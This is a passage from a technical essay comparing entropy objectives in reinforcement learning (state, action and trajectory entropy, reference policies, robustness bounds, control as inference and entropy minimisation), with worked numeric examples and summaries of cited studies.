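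Sensor noise causes the opposite error. A robot with a faulty camera can have high observation entropy while standing still. If the designer knows how noisy the sensors are, subtracting H(o|s) from the observation entropy gives a value that never exceeds the true state entropy, so a high value guarantees some coverage. The subtraction does not help the robot tell the grey rooms apart. For that, it would have to remember its movements and maintain a belief about its location. The entropy it maximised would then depend on the model used to form that belief.

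### Naming the reference

The designer can remove some of this arbitrariness by making the base measure explicit, as a reference distribution μ, and penalising divergence from it. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio and the KL divergence stay the same. If we replace a button with 35 copies and divide its reference probability among them, the agent behaves as it did before.

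Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, works out what such a penalty does when there are many paths to the same product. With a reference policy μ, the optimal agent reaches the end product x with probability proportional to

μ(x) · exp(r(x)/α),

where μ(x) is the probability that the reference policy would end at x. The number of paths no longer appears in the formula, but the habits of the reference policy do.

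A uniform reference may look like a way to avoid having a preference, but we still have to decide what it should be uniform over. In the Left/Right example without rewards, the agent simply follows the reference, with these results:

| Uniform over | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| the buttons in each state | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| the distinct next states in each state | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| the paths | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
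| the end states | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The rows for buttons and paths differ because the number of actions varies from state to state. The uniform policy doesn't solve the problem of copied buttons either. With 35 copies of "right" in the four-room grid, it still goes right 92% of the time.

Choosing a reference, like choosing a target for the state marginal, also amounts to choosing a reward, because the penalty has the same effect as an entropy bonus plus a reward of α log μ(x) for each outcome x. In the table, choosing uniform paths would give Y an advantage of α log 3 over X, while choosing uniform buttons would give X an advantage of α log(4/3) over Y.

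Naming μ is still worthwhile because it lets others see the assumption and argue with it. Sometimes there is a good reason to choose a particular reference. Deleu, for example, describes an agent that samples hypotheses in proportion to their probability given the data. When a new observation arrives, the old policy becomes the reference and the reward is the log-likelihood of the observation. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the likelihood. The earlier data therefore determine most of the reference, but not the prior the agent started with. To make that prior uniform, the designer again has to decide which hypotheses count as different.

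For language models, the usual reference is the model before reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues include a penalty of this kind as an option in their general form of the training objective. If every correct response earns the same reward, an exact solution leaves the relative probabilities of correct responses unchanged. The number of possible wordings then no longer matters, and the model retains all of its effective strategies. The losses that Yu, Li and Wu measured would have to come from a weak or missing penalty, or from training that stops short of the optimum. But a strategy that accounted for 1% of the original model's correct responses would still account for 1%. A designer who wanted the model to use that strategy more often would need a different reference, and would have to decide which solutions count as the same strategy in order to construct it.

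## What each objective does for exploration and robustness

Several groups have compared how well agents trained with these objectives explore or cope with changes in their environment. Most of the experiments are small, and some of the measured differences may have causes other than entropy.

### Covering an unfamiliar environment

Lee and colleagues made an early comparison in 2019. They began with a gridworld of two crossing hallways where moves are noisy. The cell at the crossing is a "noisy TV" whose randomness they could adjust. The world is small enough to solve each method's problem exactly, so errors in function approximation cannot explain the results. The agent that maximised state entropy spread its visits evenly however noisy the crossing was. An agent that maximised action entropy and three agents with curiosity bonuses all spent too much time at the noisy cell.

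The action-entropy agent has four moves in every cell, so without rewards it acts uniformly at random. The map and the noise determine where it spends its time, but its objective doesn't favor noise.

The larger tests used soft actor-critic as the action-entropy method. In one, each agent trained for a million steps controlling a simulated arm that could push a block around a table. State marginal matching covered the positions of the block and the gripper at least as evenly as every other method. Lee and colleagues concede that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the measure of exploration is the quantity their own method maximises.

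The other test used a real three-fingered robot hand that turns a knob. Lee and colleagues trained each agent five times in simulation and then ran it on the hand for 100 episodes. The agents trained with state marginal matching turned the knob more often and further in both directions than those trained with soft actor-critic. The one-sided p-values were 0.046 for the number of rotations, 0.019 for the largest clockwise angle and 0.001 for the largest counter-clockwise angle. If we divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by three to allow for three tests, only the last is significant. When Lee and colleagues trained agents directly on the hand, for about nine hours with each method, state marginal matching again covered a wider range of angles.

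The gap was widest in a navigation task where a point starts at the centre of three, five or seven long hallways and gets the same reward at the end of each. State marginal matching reached the end of about 60% of the hallways during training, while soft actor-critic rarely reached more than 20%. An agent that takes random steps makes little progress down a hallway because the steps mostly cancel out, and once it has found one reward, it gains little by looking for another.

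It is less clear how much of this is due to the objective. On the arm, state marginal matching also needed only a quarter as many episodes as the best curiosity method to find hidden goals. But when Lee and colleagues removed the averaging over past policies, their method did about as well as that curiosity method. Adding the averaging to the older methods also improved their coverage. So the advantage over curiosity may come mostly from keeping a mixture of policies. This doesn't obviously explain the results against soft actor-critic.

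Tiapkin and colleagues computed the optimal policies for their 31-state Double Chain directly, so the learning algorithm doesn't affect the comparison. Maximising trajectory entropy gave almost random actions, while maximising visitation entropy covered the chain far more evenly. Maximising cumulative action entropy would give completely random actions.

Suppose a run starts in the middle of the chain, 15 steps from either end, and has 19 moves. An agent that moves at random reaches an end about once in 1,240 runs. One that picks a direction and keeps to it, stepping back 10% of the time, reaches an end in 71% of runs. To cover the whole chain over many runs, an agent needs to vary its initial direction randomly but then move with very little randomness.

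### When even coverage is the right target

Lee and colleagues also derive a condition under which a uniform target makes sense. Suppose the agent will have to find a goal, and we know the probability p(g) of each possible location g. They prove an upper bound on the expected number of episodes until the agent finds the goal. If reaching a goal means visiting its exact state, the target distribution that minimises this bound is proportional to √p(g). If all locations are equally likely, this target is uniform and the agent should maximise state entropy.

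We can check the square root with two rooms. A key is in room A with probability 0.9 and in room B with probability 0.1, and the agent can search one room per run. If it searches A with probability q each time, it needs 0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q) runs on average. This is 2 runs whether it searches the rooms equally often or in proportion to their probabilities. Searching in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which are in the ratio 3 to 1, means q = 0.75 and takes 1.6 runs. An agent that remembered its earlier searches would need only 1.1 runs on average, by searching A first and then B.

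In this problem the agent doesn't know where something is and finds out by visiting places, so its visits are a reasonable measure of how much it has explored. But if it doesn't know how the environment works, it can learn more from some ways of reaching a state than from others, and the state marginal does not distinguish them.

Viteri and colleagues make this precise with the three-state environment mentioned at the start. The agent begins in a start state and chooses TEST or RANDOM. RANDOM leads to state 0 or state 1 with equal probability. TEST always leads to the same one of the two, but the agent doesn't know which. This hidden fact about the environment is θ. After the first move, the agent stays in the state it reached forever.

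Let p be the probability of TEST. With discount factor γ, the share of the marginal is 1 − γ for the start, γ(1 + p)/2 for the state that TEST leads to and γ(1 − p)/2 for the other one. By the chain rule, the state entropy is

h(γ) + γ · h((1 + p)/2),

where h is the entropy of a coin. The second term is highest when the two end states are equally likely, which requires p = 0. So every policy that maximises state entropy chooses RANDOM and learns nothing about θ.

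We can also measure how much an observer would learn about θ from seeing the agent's state at a random moment. If both values of θ are equally likely beforehand, an observer who doesn't know θ considers states 0 and 1 equally likely whatever p is, so their uncertainty about the state is fixed at h(γ) + γ bits. This is the sum of the state entropy for a given θ and the information the state provides about θ.

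| Probability of TEST | State entropy for a given θ (bits, γ = 0.9) | Information about θ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

Each row adds up to 1.37 bits, so in this environment maximising state entropy is the same as minimising the information the state gives about θ. Averaging the state distribution over both values of θ before computing its entropy would not help, because every policy would then have the same score.

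Including the action in the marginal helps a little, since TEST then counts as something to visit. By the same calculation, the policy that maximizes state-action entropy chooses TEST 17% of the time for γ = 0.9 and only 3% for γ = 0.99. The maximum occupancy principle does better. In Viteri and colleagues' five-state environment, its optimal policy chooses TEST a third of the time, because the noisy alternative earns one extra bit. With action entropy alone, the optimal policy would choose TEST half the time.

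These results concern exact optima in environments designed to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it arises in practice. They also evaluate a policy on a single run without resets, whereas Hazan and colleagues' algorithm, for example, relies on repeated resets. An agent that learns a state-entropy policy by trial and error would probably try TEST during training, and its stored data would then contain the answer even if its final policy never took the test again. If the answer gave access to many more states, maximising state entropy would favour finding it out.

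Agents that maximise surprise or their own influence over the environment can also ignore an informative action, as another of Viteri and colleagues' examples shows. A reward for information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about which environment the agent is in, gives TEST one bit and RANDOM zero. Viteri and colleagues prove that if the list of possible environments is finite and each has positive prior probability, a strictly more informative policy always has higher total information gain. The designer has to supply that list and the prior probabilities, which is hard for a robot in an ordinary building.

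### The opponent behind each bonus

An entropy bonus can also be seen as protection against an opponent who may change the rewards to hurt a policy after we fix it. Eysenbach and Levine showed that the soft reinforcement learning objective equals the policy's expected reward under the worst change within a certain permitted set. Ashlag and colleagues extended this result to state entropy and made the dependence on the temperature explicit.

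Let p be the distribution whose entropy we reward, over n alternatives, and let Δ(x) be the amount by which the opponent lowers the reward of alternative x. The opponent has a budget ε:

α log [(1/n) Σ exp(Δ(x)/α)] ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is a kind of average of the cuts that gives extra weight to large ones. The most damaging choice within the budget is

Δ(x) = ε + α log [n · p(x)],

so the opponent cuts most where the agent goes most often. Averaging this over p gives a total loss of ε + α D(p‖uniform), and the worst-case reward is

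E[r] − ε + α [H(p) − log n].

Only the expected reward and the entropy depend on the policy, so maximising the worst case is the same as maximising expected reward plus α times entropy. For state entropy, x is a state and p is the state marginal. For action entropy, x is an action, p is the policy in the current state, and the budget applies to the average over visited states.

The temperature α determines how concentrated the cuts can be. Ashlag and colleagues prove that as α approaches zero, no single cut can exceed ε. As α grows, only the plain average of the cuts has to stay below ε. On a grid of 64 cells with ε = 0.01, the opponent could take at most 0.01 from any cell when α is near zero, but at a very high temperature it could take 0.64 from one cell and nothing from the others.

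A fork with two corridors, each ten cells long, shows how the two opponents differ. The agent makes ten decisions. It first chooses a corridor, then chooses nine times between two ways of stepping forward that have the same effect. Let α = 1 and ε = 0, and count only the corridor cells as states. The table gives the total reward each opponent can take from a run, in nats.

| Policy | Loss to the action-entropy opponent | Loss to the state-entropy opponent |
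|---|---|---|
| Fixed corridor, fixed steps | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Fixed corridor, random steps | 0.69 | 6.93 |
| Random corridor, fixed steps | 6.24 | 0 |
| Random corridor, random steps | 0 | 0 |

The action-entropy opponent responds to each decision separately, so the coin toss that picks the corridor protects the agent in only one decision out of ten. The state-entropy opponent responds to where the agent spends its time and can cut the reward along a whole route. Against this second opponent, the coin toss removes the entire loss and the random steps don't help. This makes precise Ashlag and colleagues' intuition that action entropy spreads an agent around one route while state entropy spreads it over several.

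### When the environment itself changes

A blocked road changes the transitions, which is a harder problem than a change in the rewards. Eysenbach and Levine's main theorem gives a lower bound on performance under changed transitions, but the agent has to train on a different reward from the one we care about:

r̄(s,a) = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H(P(·|s,a)).

The original reward r must be positive. The logarithm heavily penalises very low rewards, and the second term gives the agent a bonus for going where the environment is random. The rationale is that an opponent will find such behaviour harder to exploit.

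Soft reinforcement learning then adds the action entropies, which complete the trajectory entropy except for the entropy of the starting state. So the theorem shows that the average log reward plus *trajectory* entropy bounds performance in a changed environment. It applies to the usual action-entropy objective only if every action has equally random outcomes, which makes the transition term constant. Eysenbach and Levine mention this special case and note that computing the term otherwise requires some knowledge of the dynamics.

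The set of changes that the theorem covers grows with the policy's entropy. If a policy has 10 bits of entropy over the run, the opponent's budget is at least 10 bits. The bound is better suited to comparing policies than to guaranteeing a score, because the budget does not appear on its right-hand side. For example, for a single step with a reward of 1, one possible next state and two equally likely actions, the formula gives a lower bound of 2, but reward plus entropy is only 1.69 even when the opponent changes nothing.

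Ashlag and colleagues' bound for state entropy does subtract the budget. If rewards are positive and the opponent can change the transitions within a set defined by their effect on the state marginal, the expected reward is at least

exp(E[log r] + α [H(ρ) − log S] − ε),

where S is the number of states. Adding action entropy at the same temperature covers the same changes but makes the bound lower. Ashlag and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight, so it doesn't follow that action entropy makes an agent less robust.

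A solid wall falls outside both guarantees. Both measure a change by the ratio of the old probability of a transition or state to the new one. If a wall now occupies a cell the agent used to pass through, the new probability is zero and the ratio is infinite, which exceeds any budget. The theorems cover changes that make the usual route less reliable, but not the blocked routes tested in the obstacle experiments.

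Ashlag and colleagues also prove that no entropy bonus can exactly solve a problem of robustness to changed transitions. Suppose every state gives the same reward. The agent then earns the same amount per step whatever the transitions are, so the opponent can do no damage and the correct bonus is zero. A bonus that depends only on the policy and the original transitions doesn't change with the rewards, so it would always have to be zero, and entropy is not. An exact bonus would have to depend on the rewards, since a detour, for example, matters only if the agent has something to reach.

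### Blocked paths and scattered obstacles

In Eysenbach and Levine's pushing task, action entropy helped the agent get around a new obstacle. Ashlag and colleagues compared training with no entropy bonus, with action entropy, and with state entropy. For each bonus, they used the largest weight that reduced performance on the original task by less than 5%. They trained 25 agents per method and tested each for 200 episodes.

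Their first environment was an empty 8-by-8 grid from the MiniGrid suite, with the start and goal in opposite corners. After training, they changed the grid in three ways.

With a six-cell wall across a random column, agents trained with state entropy reached the goal clearly more often than the others. With seven single blocks in random places, both kinds of entropy helped, and action entropy had a slight advantage. With the goal moved to a random cell, both helped again, but state entropy helped more, especially when the new goal was far from the old one. This is roughly what one would expect from the two opponents. An agent that has learned only one route does badly when it meets a wall or the goal moves far away, but it can get around a single block with a small sidestep.

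In the second environment, Pusher, a simulated robot arm pushes a puck to a goal. After training, a barrier of three blocks obstructs the usual path. State entropy again did best. With the barrier in place, raising the weight on state entropy increased the success rate up to a point, then made little difference.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Eysenbach and Levine compared action entropy with no entropy, while Ashlag and colleagues also compared it with a stronger method. The two papers may also have used different amounts of randomness. Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness requires a fairly large entropy weight, which the 5% limit may have ruled out. Ashlag and colleagues also used A2C and PPO, two policy-gradient algorithms that usually add action entropy only to the update. If theirs did, the comparison is weaker evidence about soft reinforcement learning than about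 the simpler bonus of Mnih and colleagues.

The agents trained with state entropy also had a bonus for action entropy, which complicates the comparison too. Without that bonus, training was unstable. To separate the two effects, Ashlag and colleagues took a trained agent, removed the action bonus and continued training for two million steps. The agent's action entropy fell a good deal, but it coped with the obstacle about as well as before. This is fairly good evidence that the robustness came from the state entropy bonus.

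State entropy also needs more data. Ashlag and colleagues split each batch of 32 runs into groups and estimated the entropy within each group. With groups of four, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over action entropy, and with too few runs it could do worse. This is partly because it can reward a fixed detour, as we saw in the two-by-six grid. Performance on the original task hardly changed, so a designer who never tested with an obstacle would not notice the problem.

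They also chose which part of the state to include in the entropy bonus. In Pusher, they used the puck's position on the table and ignored the arm's joints. This was the right choice because the obstacle blocked the puck, but it built some knowledge of the coming disturbance into the objective. The same bonus might not make the agent any more robust to a stiff joint.

### Tasks with little room for error

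Random actions work badly when most actions are mistakes. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that twice chooses a number between −1 and 1. If the first number is negative, the agent reaches a good state, where a second number within 0.1 of zero gives a reward of 1 and any other number gives −20. If the first number is zero or positive, the agent reaches a bad state, where every choice gives −1.

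An ordinary agent picks a negative number first and then something close to zero. At a temperature of 1, the soft values are

good state: log(0.2 · e¹ + 1.8 · e⁻²⁰) = −0.61
bad state: log(2 · e⁻¹) = −0.31.

The bad state has the higher value because the agent can act fully at random there. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the exact soft-optimal policy goes to the bad state 57% of the time. Soft actor-critic did worse, and nearly every run ended in a loss, because it represents the policy by a single bell-shaped curve, which settled in the half that leads to the bad state.

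This depends on the temperature, the width of the safe interval, and the entropy being part of the return. By the same formula, the good state has the higher value if the temperature is below 0.87 or the interval covers more than about 14% of the range. If the entropy bonus is only in the update, the agent goes to the good state 88% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, in any decision problem with continuous actions, one can insert extra states after any given state so that the best ordinary policy stays the same but the soft-optimal policy at that state becomes anything one likes. As in the example, one range of actions continues as before, another leads to a dead end, and the widths and rewards set the soft values. Doing this at every state can make soft reinforcement learning converge to the worst policy of the original problem. The theorem shows that such traps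 can exist for an agent that has learned perfectly, but not how common they are.

The experiments suggest that they do occur. Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with PPO, which had no entropy bonus, on six control tasks with five training runs each. Soft actor-critic did worse at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor drone and walking with a four-legged robot. It did better at swinging up a two-link arm, hopping, and getting round a wall between the agent and its goal. Soft actor-critic learned quickly with a simplified model of the drone, but it always failed with a realistic one in which it had to control four rotors separately, a task at which PPO succeeded.

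Soft actor-critic and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so comparing them is only weak evidence of entropy's effect. Two further tests are more convincing. Zhang and colleagues trained a second critic on the same data without the entropy term. When the vehicle was about to leave the path, the critic with entropy gave higher values to steering further away, while the other gave higher values to braking and steering back. They then changed soft actor-critic to ignore entropy wherever the two critics' values differed greatly, and it learned to control both the vehicle and the drone. They don't offer this as a practical algorithm, because finding those differences requires searching the action space at every state. Tuning the temperature automatically helped on some of the difficult tasks, but soft actor-critic still did not outperform PPO on them.

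On the tasks where soft actor-critic did better, the same distortion was useful. PPO got stuck in front of the wall because moving straight towards the goal earned reward at first. The entropy term made other directions attractive even though they looked worse at the time, and some of them led round the wall. Whether this helps depends on how serious a mistake is. The hopping robot could recover from a risky step, but the drone often could not.

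Entropy bonuses can also increase the risk of rare disasters. Ashlag and colleagues prove that for any temperature and any amount, there is an environment where an entropy bonus, whether on actions or states, lowers the average return of the worst runs by at least that amount. Suppose one action always earns 10, while another earns almost 120 nine times in ten and otherwise loses 980, for an average just below 10. An agent without a bonus always takes the safe action. An agent with a bonus takes the risky one almost half the time, because the averages are nearly equal and entropy doesn't depend on how bad an outcome could be. In the worst 5% of its runs, it loses about 980.

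### Which objective for which purpose

The evidence supports different choices for different purposes, though for some of them it is thin.

| Purpose | Objective with the best support | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a reward that could be in any state, over many runs | State entropy, or a target proportional to √p(g) | The designer has to choose the right state variables |
| Learning how an environment works | Information gain | It needs a list of possible environments and a prior |
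| Getting through when a main route is blocked | State entropy, estimated from many runs | The direct evidence is one grid and one simulated arm |
| Coping with small, scattered obstacles | Action entropy | Its advantage over state entropy was slight |
| Escaping a poor first solution when mistakes are cheap | Action entropy in the return | It can mislead the agent when mistakes are expensive |
| Precise control | Reward alone, or very little entropy | The agent may explore too little |
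| Avoiding rare disasters | A separate limit or a measure of risk | No entropy term does this |

Trajectory entropy is missing from the table. None of these experiments gives a reason to prefer it for exploration. Eysenbach and Levine's bound is an argument for using it for robustness to changes in the transitions, but none of the experiments tested it separately from action entropy. Its clearest use is making an agent hard to predict, as in the courier example.

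A project may need different objectives at different stages. A team building a delivery drone could use state entropy in a simulator to collect varied flights, add some action entropy while the drone learns to steer, and remove most of the action entropy before the drone flies near people.

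## Whether control as inference settles the choice

Control as inference appears to show that probability theory singles out one entropy, in which case we would not need to choose one by its purpose. It treats acting well as an inference problem in which we build a probabilistic model of trajectories, condition it on success and approximate the result with a policy. A bonus for cumulative action entropy then appears in the derivation without anyone explicitly adding it.

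### Conditioning on success

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard derivation. Levine adds a variable to every time step that records whether the step succeeded, and sets the probability of success to exp(r(s,a)). Rewards must then be zero or negative, which we can ensure by subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them. A reward of 0 means certain success, and −1 means success with probability 0.37.

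Now suppose we learn that every step was a success. If the agent was choosing its actions uniformly at random, and every state offers the same number of them, Bayes' rule gives each trajectory the probability

p\*(τ) ∝ p(s₁) · Π P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) · exp[Σ r(s_t,a_t)].

In a deterministic environment, the probability of each possible trajectory is therefore proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The policy of soft reinforcement learning at a temperature of 1 produces exactly this distribution.

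Conditioning on success can favor risky actions when the environment is random. Suppose a robot can take a detour, for a reward of −1, or cross an old bridge. The bridge holds half the time, for a reward of 0, and otherwise collapses, for a reward of −100. The detour succeeds with probability exp(−1) = 0.368 and the crossing with probability 0.5, because it succeeds whenever the bridge holds. If both routes are equally likely beforehand, a robot that succeeded took the bridge with probability 0.5/0.868 = 0.58, and in that case the bridge almost certainly held.

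This inference about the past is correct, because a robot that acted at random and succeeded probably crossed a bridge that happened to hold. But crossing has an expected reward of −50, so it is a bad plan.

Levine traces the problem to the equation for Q, which becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s′)].

The soft Bellman equation has E[V(s′)] in place of the last term. The last term averages exponentials, so it depends mostly on the best outcome and makes the agent over-optimistic and risk-seeking. In effect, the calculation lets the agent change the environment's probabilities, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the true ones. The penalty for making the bridge certain to hold is log 2 ≈ 0.69, which is less than the detour's penalty of 1.

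### Where the action entropy comes from

To correct this, Levine holds the dynamics fixed and lets only the policy vary. Let p^π be the distribution over trajectories under policy π. We choose the policy that minimises D(p^π‖p\*). Both distributions contain the same factors for the starting state and the transitions, so these cancel:

−D(p^π‖p\*) = E[Σ r(s_t,a_t)] + E[Σ H(π(·|s_t))] − log Z,

where Z is the constant that makes p\* sum to 1. The first two terms are expected reward plus cumulative action entropy. Dividing the rewards by α gives the objective for any other temperature. The bridge now has a Q of −50, and the robot crosses it with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²².

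The cancellation also explains why the bonus is for action entropy. The average of −log p^π is the entropy of the whole trajectory, including the environment's randomness. The target p\* contains the environment's probabilities too, and these cancel the environment's contribution to the entropy. If the target weighted every possible trajectory by exp(Σ r) alone, regardless of how likely the environment makes it, nothing would cancel and the bonus would be for trajectory entropy.

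### The argument in four steps

We can now state the case against reading a goal off the model:

1. The model fixes a distribution over trajectories.
2. An objective for policies must also say which distribution induced by the policy we compare, with which target, and by which divergence.
3. Different answers can make different policies optimal.
4. So the model alone does not select the goal.

The first premise favors control as inference, because the designer has already made some decisions in specifying the model. One is the choice of action prior, the distribution of actions before conditioning, which acts as a reference policy. In the earlier Left/Right example without rewards, a uniform prior gives Right a probability of 1/2, while omitting the prior gives 4/5. Levine points out that we can move any non-uniform action prior into the reward, but this changes the reward.

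In a deterministic environment, conditioning largely gives an answer without any divergence, which is an objection to the second premise. Some policy reproduces p\* exactly, and both directions of the KL divergence are zero for that policy. In a random environment there may be no such policy, because p\* changes the probabilities of the transitions as well as the actions. We then need a way to measure which policy is closest to p\*.

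Reversing the divergence changes the result in the bridge example, even with the same model, target and fixed dynamics. When we minimise D(p\*‖p^π) instead of D(p^π‖p\*), the only term that depends on the policy is −E[Σ log π(a_t|s_t)], averaged over p\*. The policy that minimises this term copies the action probabilities of p\*. This restores all the optimism that fixing the dynamics had removed, and the robot crosses the bridge 58% of the time.

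Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, give a practical reason for the usual direction. That direction requires samples from the policy, which we can run, while the other requires samples from the target, which we don't know how to sample. This is a good reason for an algorithm designer, but it has nothing to do with what the agent ought to achieve. The paper also describes the target as "one possible choice".

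Other choices give the other objectives we have met:

| Distribution induced by the policy | Target | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | Environment's probabilities times exp(reward) | Reward plus cumulative action entropy |
| Trajectories | exp(reward) alone | Reward plus trajectory entropy |
| Visited states | exp(reward of the state) | Reward plus state entropy |

The objectives in all three rows use the divergence from the policy's distribution to the target but, as we saw earlier, their optimal policies differ even without rewards.

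A deterministic environment removes the problem of measuring closeness, but the designer must still decide that the agent should imitate p\*. The agent could instead follow the most probable trajectory under p\*, which is the one with the highest reward. We can use Bayes' rule to infer how a randomly acting agent probably behaved if it succeeded, but not to decide whether another agent should behave the same way.

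There is also more than one way to cast reinforcement learning as inference. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticises Levine's framing and starts instead from Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a possible environment from its beliefs and acts optimally for it.

### One model, several entropy weights

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows that "planning as inference" refers to several different calculations. Each maximises the expected log-weight of a trajectory plus an entropy term, and only the entropy term differs. The log-weight is the log of the environment's probabilities plus λ times the reward, where λ controls how much the agent seeks risk.

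The next table applies four of these types to the bridge with λ = 1, where x is the current state, a is the action and x′ is the next state. It omits the entropy of the starting state because that state is known.

| Type of inference | Entropy counted at each step | What it finds | P(bridge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | H(a\|x) + H(x′\|x,a) | How a random agent acted, given success | 0.58 |
| Planning | H(x′\|x,a) | The policy with the highest average of exp(λ · reward) | 1 |
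| Marginal MAP | H(x′,a\|x) − H(a) | The best list of actions fixed in advance | 1 |
| MAP | none | The single most probable trajectory, given success | 1 |

The answer from maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose that when the bridge holds, traffic puts the robot in one of two lanes with equal probability. If the state records the lane, each successful crossing has a weight of 0.25, against 0.368 for the detour, and MAP inference switches to the detour. The other three answers stay the same.

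Marginal inference and planning differ only in whether they include action entropy. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that a generalised form of soft reinforcement learning interpolates between them by giving action entropy a weight of αλ, where α is the temperature. Ordinary soft reinforcement learning is the limit as λ approaches zero, where the dynamics must keep their true probabilities. So λ sets how much the agent relies on luck, and α sets how much it values random actions. A planner with no action entropy takes the detour when λ is below log 2 = 0.69 and the bridge when it is above.

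"What Type of Inference is Planning?" treats planning as a distinct type of inference and shows that, as λ approaches zero, it gives the policy that maximises expected reward. But the paper defines the utility first and then derives the entropy weights that produce it, so the weights encode the goal chosen at the start.

In 5,000 small random environments, their approximate planning method made better choices than even exact versions of the other types of inference when outcomes were very random. When outcomes were nearly certain, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better. In another environment, the agent could accept a penalty to reduce its need to react to chance events. Their planner kept reacting and earned a reward of 1, while a marginal MAP planner, which cannot plan reactions in advance, took the penalty and earned 0.33.

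Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, and Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, extend the comparison to active inference, which makes reducing uncertainty part of the agent's objective. They start from marginal inference and add entropy corrections to the quantity it minimises. If we fix the transitions at their true probabilities and assume that every state offers equally many actions, several of these corrections lead back to familiar objectives:

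| Correction to the quantity minimised | Their name | What the agent then maximises |
|---|---|---|
| None | Marginal inference | Reward plus cumulative action entropy |
| Add action entropy | Planning | Reward |
| Subtract transition entropy | Maximum ambiguity planning | Reward plus trajectory entropy |
| Do both | Risk-minimising planning | Reward plus transition entropy |

The right-hand column follows from the cancellation in Levine's derivation. Trajectory entropy, cumulative action entropy and the absence of an entropy bonus are therefore three corrections to the same model.

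The 2026 paper specifies a planner through three separate choices: the generative model, which variables the agent controls or observes, and the entropy correction. According to the paper, the correction selects the objective. For active inference, the correction also includes observation terms that reward the agent for making informative observations.

Nuijten and colleagues tested the corrections on three grid worlds with features hidden from the agent, running 1,000 episodes per method:

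| Correction | Frozen Lake (success) | RockSample (average reward) | Wumpus World (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning and transition entropy | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Full active inference | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In RockSample, the agent can leave for a fixed reward or collect rocks that may be good or bad. Collecting an unchecked rock loses reward on average, so agents without the observation terms went straight to the exit. The full active inference agent checked the rocks first and collected 98.7% of the good ones. All four agents had the same model of the world, including what a check could reveal.

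### Agents that minimise entropy

Every objective so far has rewarded entropy, but an objective can also penalize it. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) train agents to lower state entropy, which they describe as the opposite of what Hazan, Lee and their colleagues do. During a run, the agent fits a density model to the states it has visited. Its reward for reaching state s is log p(s) under that model, so familiar states earn higher rewards.

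In an environment where nothing happens unless the agent acts, the agent could satisfy this objective by standing still. Berseth and colleagues therefore use unstable environments, where disruption comes from outside. Tetris keeps adding blocks, enemies in the game Doom keep shooting, and random forces push a simulated humanoid. Without any task reward, their agents learned to clear rows, avoid damage and stay upright. An agent that seeks novelty can find plenty of it in these environments without resisting the disruption.

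The objective need not make an agent avoid unfamiliar states. In their example of a robot in changing weather, building a shelter exposes the robot to unfamiliar states at first, but conditions inside are more predictable afterwards, so a far-sighted robot may build one.

When the agent minimizes state entropy instead of maximizing it, a deterministic policy is enough, because state entropy is concave in the visit frequencies and so has a minimum at a corner of the achievable set. The oscillation between two rooms also disappears, because the room the agent visits more often now gives more reward, so the agent stays there. However, the agent can get stuck in whichever habit it forms first.

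*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets the agent choose whether to minimise or maximise surprise. The paper's premise is that minimising works best in high-entropy environments and maximising works best in low-entropy ones. A bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options gives the highest reward, picks between the two according to how much the agent changes the surprise it experiences. The designer no longer makes this choice but still sets the criterion for it, which is influence over surprise.

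Another reason to want low entropy is that it makes robots more predictable to the people working near them. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) maximise reward minus k times the long-run entropy per step of the state sequence. Suppose a short route gives a reward of −8 but passes four junctions where traffic sends the robot into one of two lanes with equal probability, while a long route gives −10 and has no such junctions. Each junction adds one bit of entropy, so if the penalty is k per bit, the robot takes the long route when k is above 0.5. A bonus for trajectory entropy would instead increase the short route's advantage.

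Penalising only action entropy would not have this effect. Some deterministic policy earns the maximum reward, so at the optimum the penalty would only break ties between policies that earn it.

Researchers who minimise entropy disagree about which entropy to use, as do those who maximise it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that an agent moving back and forth between two states can, like the corridor walker earlier, have almost no trajectory entropy but high state entropy. Their objective favours this behaviour, while a penalty on state entropy would make the agent stay in one place.

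*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) minimises another quantity, the entropy of the action sequence once the state sequence is known, to encourage simple behaviour such as repetitive gaits. For the coin-tossing office robot, this entropy was 1.21 bits. It is zero whenever every action can be worked out from the states, no matter how randomly the agent chose its actions.

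Minimising entropy and maximising it lead to different behaviour even in a single decision. In *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization*, Allahverdyan, Galstyan and colleagues (2018) find that an agent that minimises entropy can give low-utility options a sizeable probability and can show effects resembling cognitive dissonance. They find neither when the agent maximises entropy.

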